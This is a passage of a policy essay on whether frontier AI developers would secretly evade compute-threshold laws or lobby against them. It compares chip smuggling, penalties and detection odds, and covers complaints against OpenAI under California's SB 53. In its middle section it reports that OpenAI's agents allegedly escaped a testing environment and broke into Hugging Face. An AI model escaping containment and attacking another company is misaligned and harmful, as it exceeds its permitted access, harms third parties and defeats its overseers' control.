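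### Who lobbied and who allegedly cheated

In both industries, large, well-known firms lobbied openly and adjusted their business within the law. The alleged cheating involved less visible intermediaries and happened under a ban. This fits the earlier calculations, in which evading a training cap could be worth billions of dollars but evading a reporting duty was barely worthwhile. A bank with nearly $50 billion in assets could save about $880,000 a year by escaping the rules, whereas a single defendant allegedly smuggled chips worth over $300 million.

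But the intermediaries also had fewer alternatives. The head of Nvidia could take his case to the president, while a little-known trading company had almost no chance of changing American export law. A small company also has less legitimate business to lose if investigators catch it. So it is hard to tell whether the intermediaries allegedly cheated because escaping the ban was so valuable, because they couldn't lobby, or because they had little to lose.

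Nvidia's case is some evidence that size and visibility themselves discourage evasion. The company had billions of dollars at stake under the same ban, and no official has accused it of smuggling. But a manufacturer gets paid for a chip even if the buyer later smuggles it, so it can profit from evasion without taking part. If the reports about Megaspeed's subsidiary are right, the contrast between the visible company that complied and the obscure one that allegedly didn't is weaker than it looks.

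Two cases can't establish a general rule, and choosing another case would have given a different impression. Volkswagen, for example, was one of the world's largest carmakers when it admitted in 2015 that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests.

The evidence is also biased toward failed evasion. Lobbying leaves public filings and letters, and redesigned chips appear in product catalogs, but smuggling is recorded only if someone discovers it. Investigators may find it easier to catch a careless trader than a large company with good lawyers and complicated accounts. The 17 defendants show that some intermediaries probably cheated, but their cases are little help in estimating how many firms of any size did so without being caught.

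## Has a frontier developer evaded a compute threshold, and when might one try?

By early December 2026, no regulator or court had publicly confirmed that a frontier developer had hidden training compute to escape a threshold. Critics have repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, but those accusations concern its safety measures, not the size of its training runs.

Doubts about DeepSeek come closest to an accusation of hidden compute. The company reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters used for each token, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, chips that American rules barred it from buying. He offered no proof, and owning more chips would not show that DeepSeek used them on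 V3. Even if the reported figures were false, they would not have evaded the EU's duties, which didn't begin until August 2025.

### The complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires it to follow that framework. Less than six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of not following its own.

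OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating called for safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability, but said its substitute tests had not found it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

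The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In a new framework published in May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6, a preview of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that an older document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. The missing tiers look like a broken promise, though a court might decide that OpenAI met the law's requirements in another way.

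Officials had not published a finding on either complaint by early December. In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over a different matter, a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

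OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days before Bonta's suit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also opens with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. These cases may show that developers were careless or misleading, but they are not evidence that any developer covertly evaded a compute threshold.

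### Withholding models from Europe

Open withdrawal from a market is much better documented than evasion. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. It published the first of these models that September as part of Llama 3.2, under a license that did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use them.

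The compute threshold probably wasn't why Meta withheld its multimodal models from Europe. In the same month it announced that decision, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B there, a text model trained with nearly four times the EU's 10^25 threshold. The withheld models were much smaller. Meta's main dispute in Europe was with privacy regulators, who had objected to its plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts.

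Withdrawal can also be brief. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, and launched it a month later with some changes. In both cases the public and the regulators could see what the company was doing and dispute its reasons, which they can't do when a developer evades a rule in secret.

### Why the lack of cases proves little

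The laws have had little time to produce a case. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, the EU has been able to impose fines for only four, and New York's law has not taken effect yet.

Developers also have little reason to evade these laws. The largest ones could hardly claim to be below the thresholds. If they have all complied, that may only mean that compliance is cheap.

Finally, officials have few ways to discover a hidden run. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose how much compute it used. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what a developer must publish about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and compute isn't on the list. A developer could therefore treat a model as below the threshold without falsifying a number.

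The law's ban on false statements may not help much either. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and about the developer's compliance with its own framework, so a false compute figure might not violate it. Before passing the bill, legislators also exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Whistleblowers could fill part of this gap, but SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer who schedules training runs or an accountant who pays for the chips, though either might know far more about a model's compute than the employees it does cover. Both would still have some protection under an older California law, which covers employees more generally when they report a violation of state law.

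The other disputes came to light in ways that would not expose a hidden training run. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published promises with its published safety documents. Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI says that is how it learned what its own agents had done. A developer that understates its compute leaves no public document contradicting the reported figure and no victim who would notice.

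Even an official who knows what to look for may have trouble getting records. In early October, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry. Bonta now alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If Bonta is right, investigating training compute could be even harder, because he would first need reason to suspect that a training run had taken place.

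The lack of known cases is good evidence of honesty only if hidden training runs are likely to be discovered. Suppose two developers had each hidden a run. If each had a 5 percent chance of being caught so far, there would be a 90 percent chance that nobody knew of either case. If each had an 80 percent chance, that figure would be only 4 percent. Under present laws, the chance of being caught is probably closer to 5 percent than to 80 percent.

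### When lobbying loses its advantage

A training cap gives developers the strongest incentive to evade. In the earlier example, escaping the cap was worth $5 billion, concealment cost $50 million, and a $100 million lobbying campaign had a 30 percent chance of success. The table shows the average penalty needed to deter evasion when one assumption changes at a time.

| Situation under the cap | Value of lobbying | Average penalty needed to deter evasion |
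|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.4 billion | $3.55 billion |
| Five governments must agree, with a 60 percent chance of persuading each | $289 million | $4.66 billion |
| The benefit falls by three-quarters before the law changes | $275 million | $4.68 billion |
| A developer without political access has a 5 percent chance of winning | $150 million | $4.80 billion |
| Lobbying has failed and the developer can only comply or evade | None | $4.95 billion |

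Losing the option to lobby raises the necessary penalty by about 40 percent. That could matter a lot if the penalty were already close to the minimum, but the cap itself has a far larger effect. Under the reporting duty in the same example, lobbying was worth no more than compliance, so losing that option would give a developer no added reason to cheat.

**A training cap.** A developer might not gain the full $5 billion from a secret model. If it sold a model much better than any its rivals could lawfully train, customers and officials would ask how it had trained the model. In the example, if secrecy cut the model's value to less than 29 percent of the $5 billion, lobbying would be the better choice even without any penalty. But the developer could use the model in its own research without selling it. If it did sell the model, it could credit better training methods, and outsiders would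 find this hard to disprove.

Forlini reports that on September 14, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for government support in coordinating an international treaty with China to slow AI development. If such a treaty included a compute cap, Congress could not raise it alone, so a developer would have to persuade several governments. Any of them might refuse because it benefited from restraining the others.

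But treaties can be more flexible than this suggests. Many let a country withdraw after giving notice, so a developer could focus on persuading its own government to leave. Negotiators can also make a treaty's numerical limits easier to change than the rest of its text. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement.

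Under a treaty, a government might also help its own developer cheat, a risk that a domestic law mostly avoids. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly ran a huge program to make them. A developer protected by its government would have less to fear from discovery at home, so the treaty would need inspections that did not depend on that government's honesty.

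A developer might try to evade a threshold when a training run cannot wait for lobbying to succeed. Lobbying is slow compared with AI development, as the EU's long review of its threshold shows. By the time a developer wins permission for a model, there may be no demand left for it.

This is a problem only if the law stops the developer from training. If the law only requires the developer to report the run, it can start right away and lobby while complying. Even under a cap, a developer in a hurry could ask for a temporary exemption or, if the cap applied in only one country, lawfully train in another. Secrecy can also cause delays.

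A company without political access might evade a threshold because it has almost no chance of changing the law. This motive applies better to foreign developers than to little-known domestic ones. A Chinese company could hire good lobbyists in Washington and still find that few members of Congress wanted to be seen helping it. The chip-smuggling cases suggest that little-known companies sometimes cheat when a great deal of money is at stake, but any company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations can also afford lobbyists, and it may benefit from its rivals' lobbying without paying for it.

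A developer whose lobbying has failed can't recover the money it spent, so it should ignore that money and compare the choices it still has. If it sees no chance of changing the law, those choices include compliance, evasion and a lawsuit.

xAI has taken the third course with a different kind of disclosure law. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, arguing that the data are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case has since reached an appeals court, where the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, joined a brief defending the law. The company's suit over Colorado's AI Act, which Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, also notes, followed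 in April 2026.

Suing over a law is a poor way to prepare to evade it, because a company that has challenged the law in court should expect officials to check whether it complies. The company can also ask the court to suspend the law while the case continues. A suspension would give it some of the immediate relief that evasion offers, without the need for secrecy.

### Lobbying that makes evasion easier

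A developer can both lobby and evade, though the comparison so far treats them as alternatives. It might lobby for weaker audits, narrower reports or smaller fines and then break the rule at less risk. If discovery would cost a developer $365 million, cutting the chance of discovery from 20 to 10 percent would save an evading developer an average of $36.5 million. That is several times the yearly cost of complying with the reporting duty in the earlier examples. Damania and colleagues made a similar argument about firms that lobby to keep law enforcement underfunded.

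This weakens the claim that open lobbying keeps developers honest. Developers who win a higher threshold no longer have a reason to evade it, at least for models below the new figure, but those who win fewer checks still have the same duty and can ignore it more easily.

When Microsoft lobbied the EU in 2025, it asked the Commission, in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, to state that companies could rely on "robust estimation methods" to measure training compute. It argued that no standard way of measuring training compute existed, so companies needed flexibility and legal certainty while standards developed.

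If developers can choose how to count compute, it could be harder to prove that a reported figure is false. Suppose one reasonable method puts a model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations and another at 9 × 10^24. A developer could use the second method and stay below the EU's threshold. An official who suspected dishonesty would then have to show that the choice of method was unreasonable, not just that the total was wrong.

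An honest company also has good reason to avoid a penalty for using the wrong method when nobody has agreed on the right one, so Microsoft's request doesn't show that it wanted to evade the rule. Microsoft accepted that developers should be prepared to explain their calculations, and it urged the Commission to support international standards for measuring compute, which would eventually make false figures easier to detect.

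Supporting stricter checks doesn't prove that a developer is honest either. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois audits, which a company planning to cheat seems unlikely to do, but the auditors may never check how much compute a developer used.

Companies with different intentions can make the same request, so legislators would do better to ask how a change would affect the chance of discovering evasion. They can sometimes let developers publish less without losing the evidence. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information from their public documents but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. A similar rule for training records would let a developer withhold its compute figures from competitors while preserving them for an investigator.
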